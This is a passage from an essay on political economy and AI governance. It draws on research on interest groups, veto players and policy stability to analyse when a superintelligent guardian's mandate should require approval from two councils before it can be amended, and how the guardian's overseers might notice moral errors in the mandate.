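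These studies come from the same small group of economists, so they provide less independent support than studies from three separate teams would. Democracies also tend to have more interest groups and more widely shared power. *Democracy and Policy Stability* attributes their steadier policy to the sharing of power itself. When nobody knows which policy is best, many decision-makers together change course less often than one does. The 2008 study suggests that interest groups are one way democracy steadies policy, but their effect is hard to separate from that of elections and courts.

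The pattern is different within the United States. Breunig and Koski, in *Interest groups and policy volatility*, compared ten areas of spending in all 50 states from 1984 to 2010. They measured what share of a state's interest groups worked on each area and how erratically spending in that area grew. Spending grew most steadily where this share was low or high, and most erratically where it was in between.

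Breunig and Koski explain the two kinds of calm differently. When there are few interest groups, they can keep a comfortable arrangement out of public view, which amounts to capture. When there are many, they block one another. Police budgets, which involve few groups, and welfare budgets, which involve many, were both fairly steady, while parks budgets were erratic. But parks budgets are also small, so one new project can change them by a large percentage. Interest groups are clearly a small part of the explanation, since the simplest version of the model accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in volatility.

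Still, the study shows why we can't judge a policy by how steady it is. A budget that hardly changes might reflect a fair balance between rivals or a quiet deal between a few insiders. The same applies to growth. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 1 percent every year while the other alternates between no growth and 6 percent. The second is much more volatile, but after 50 years it is about 2.6 times as large as the first.

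Berggren, Bergh and Björnskov (2015), in *What Matters for Growth in Europe?*, note that change could raise or lower growth. It can be costly at first, but it can also remove the structures that Olson blamed for sclerosis.

#### Steady and adaptable at the same time

Some governments may be both steady and adaptable. Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010), in *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, call a policy adaptable if it responds well to economic shocks, and stable if it doesn't change for other reasons. Across countries, they found no sign that more stability meant less adaptability, and countries with more veto players adapted no worse than those with fewer. They judged Chile better than Argentina at both keeping its promises and adjusting to shocks.

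They explain this partly by what politicians expect to happen later. A party that may soon lose all influence has a reason to make its policies hard to change while it can. When more parties share power, each has a better chance of still having some in the future, so it can leave policies open to revision.

This could apply to a guardian's overseers, who might write fewer permanent clauses if they expected to have a say later. But a mathematical example can show only that the effect is possible, and the comparison between countries depends on how well anyone can measure adaptability. The argument also covers only those who expect to have a say later, so it doesn't apply to digital minds with no prospect of one.

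### One veto rule, two outcomes

Suppose an amendment to the mandate needs the approval of two councils, and a faction proposes letting overseers choose their own successors. One council approves but the other refuses, so the amendment fails. The veto has prevented a small group from keeping power indefinitely.

Now suppose the original mandate protects only humans, and researchers later establish that digital minds can suffer. One council votes to amend the mandate to protect them, but the other refuses because its members' supporters profit from the minds' unpaid work. This amendment fails too, and billions of minds go on suffering. The rule and the votes are the same as before, but this time the original mandate contained a serious error.

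*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) provides a way to decide when a second approval is worth requiring. The rule makes a difference only when the councils disagree, so the question is whether proposals that divide them do more good or more harm on average. Requiring both approvals is better if

α × x₁ × p₁(1 − p₁) < (1 − α) × x₂ × p₂(1 − p₂).

Here α is the share of proposals that are good, x₁ is the benefit of a good one, and x₂ is the harm from a bad one. A council approves a good proposal with probability p₁ and a bad one with probability p₂.

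The table applies this to 100 proposals, counting each good amendment that passes as +1 and each bad one as −1. A sound mandate leaves little to improve, so suppose only 10 of the 100 proposals would improve it, while 70 would improve a flawed mandate.

| Starting mandate | How often each council judges correctly | Net result if one approval is enough | Net result if both must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
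| Sound | 80% | −22.8 | +2.8 |
| Flawed | 80% | +56.4 | +43.6 |
| Sound | 50% | −60.0 | −20.0 |
| Flawed | 50% | +30.0 | +10.0 |
| Sound | 99% | +8.2 | +9.8 |
| Flawed | 99% | +69.4 | +68.6 |

The second approval helps if the mandate is sound and otherwise does harm. If the councils judge no better than chance, the veto reduces the number of changes without improving the choice among them. If the councils are almost always right, the number of required approvals hardly matters.

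*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) describes the same problem as a trade-off between rejecting good projects and approving bad ones. For a guardian, approving a bad amendment could be far worse than rejecting a good one. If a bad amendment did 20 times as much harm as a good one did good, requiring a second approval would make sense unless more than about 95 percent of proposals were good, assuming the councils judged correctly 80 percent of the time. An amendment that let a faction seize the guardian could easily be that harmful. But leaving billions of minds to suffer could be as harmful, and an amendment that ended their suffering would then have an enormous benefit.

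The table also assumes that the councils' mistakes are honest. Suppose each council approves 80 percent of good amendments in general, but only 10 percent of those that would cost its own supporters money. Such an amendment has a 19 percent chance of passing if one approval is enough, and a 1 percent chance if both councils must approve. Olson's coalitions would do the most damage under a guardian here, because they would make the councils worst at correcting the errors that somebody profits from.

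A mandate could require two approvals for changes that would be hard to undo and only one for the rest. Protecting digital minds from cruelty might need one approval, since later overseers could withdraw the protection if it proved a mistake. Giving those minds the vote might need two, because they could then vote against losing it.

### Whether anyone would notice the error

The overseers can correct only the errors they notice. A superintelligence could report factual mistakes very well. It might find, for example, that closing the mountains saved 500 lives a year and made millions of people unhappier, but whether saving those lives justified the unhappiness is a moral question. If it judged the mandate by the mandate's own standards, it would count the mandate's moral errors as successes.

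Comparison between countries has helped people notice such errors. Someone in a country with slavery could point to another that had abolished it without collapsing. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes global governance as a single point of failure for the world, and a guardian's mandate would be one too. Letting different places try different rules would let the overseers compare results, though only on questions the mandate left open.

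Complaints are another source of evidence, but they could disappear. MacAskill observes in the Forethought essay that people will probably be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps those of their children. A population designed to endorse its rulers would not complain, however unjust the rules were. People might also alter their own minds so that they could never doubt a religion or a party. Moral progress may depend partly on new generations who don't share all their parents' views, and these technologies could end that even without a dictator or interest group.

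People who are sure that slavery is wrong might reasonably want to use technology to preserve that view, so that no later generation brings slavery back. But people in 1800 who thought slavery was justified could have used the same technology to make sure that their descendants agreed with them.
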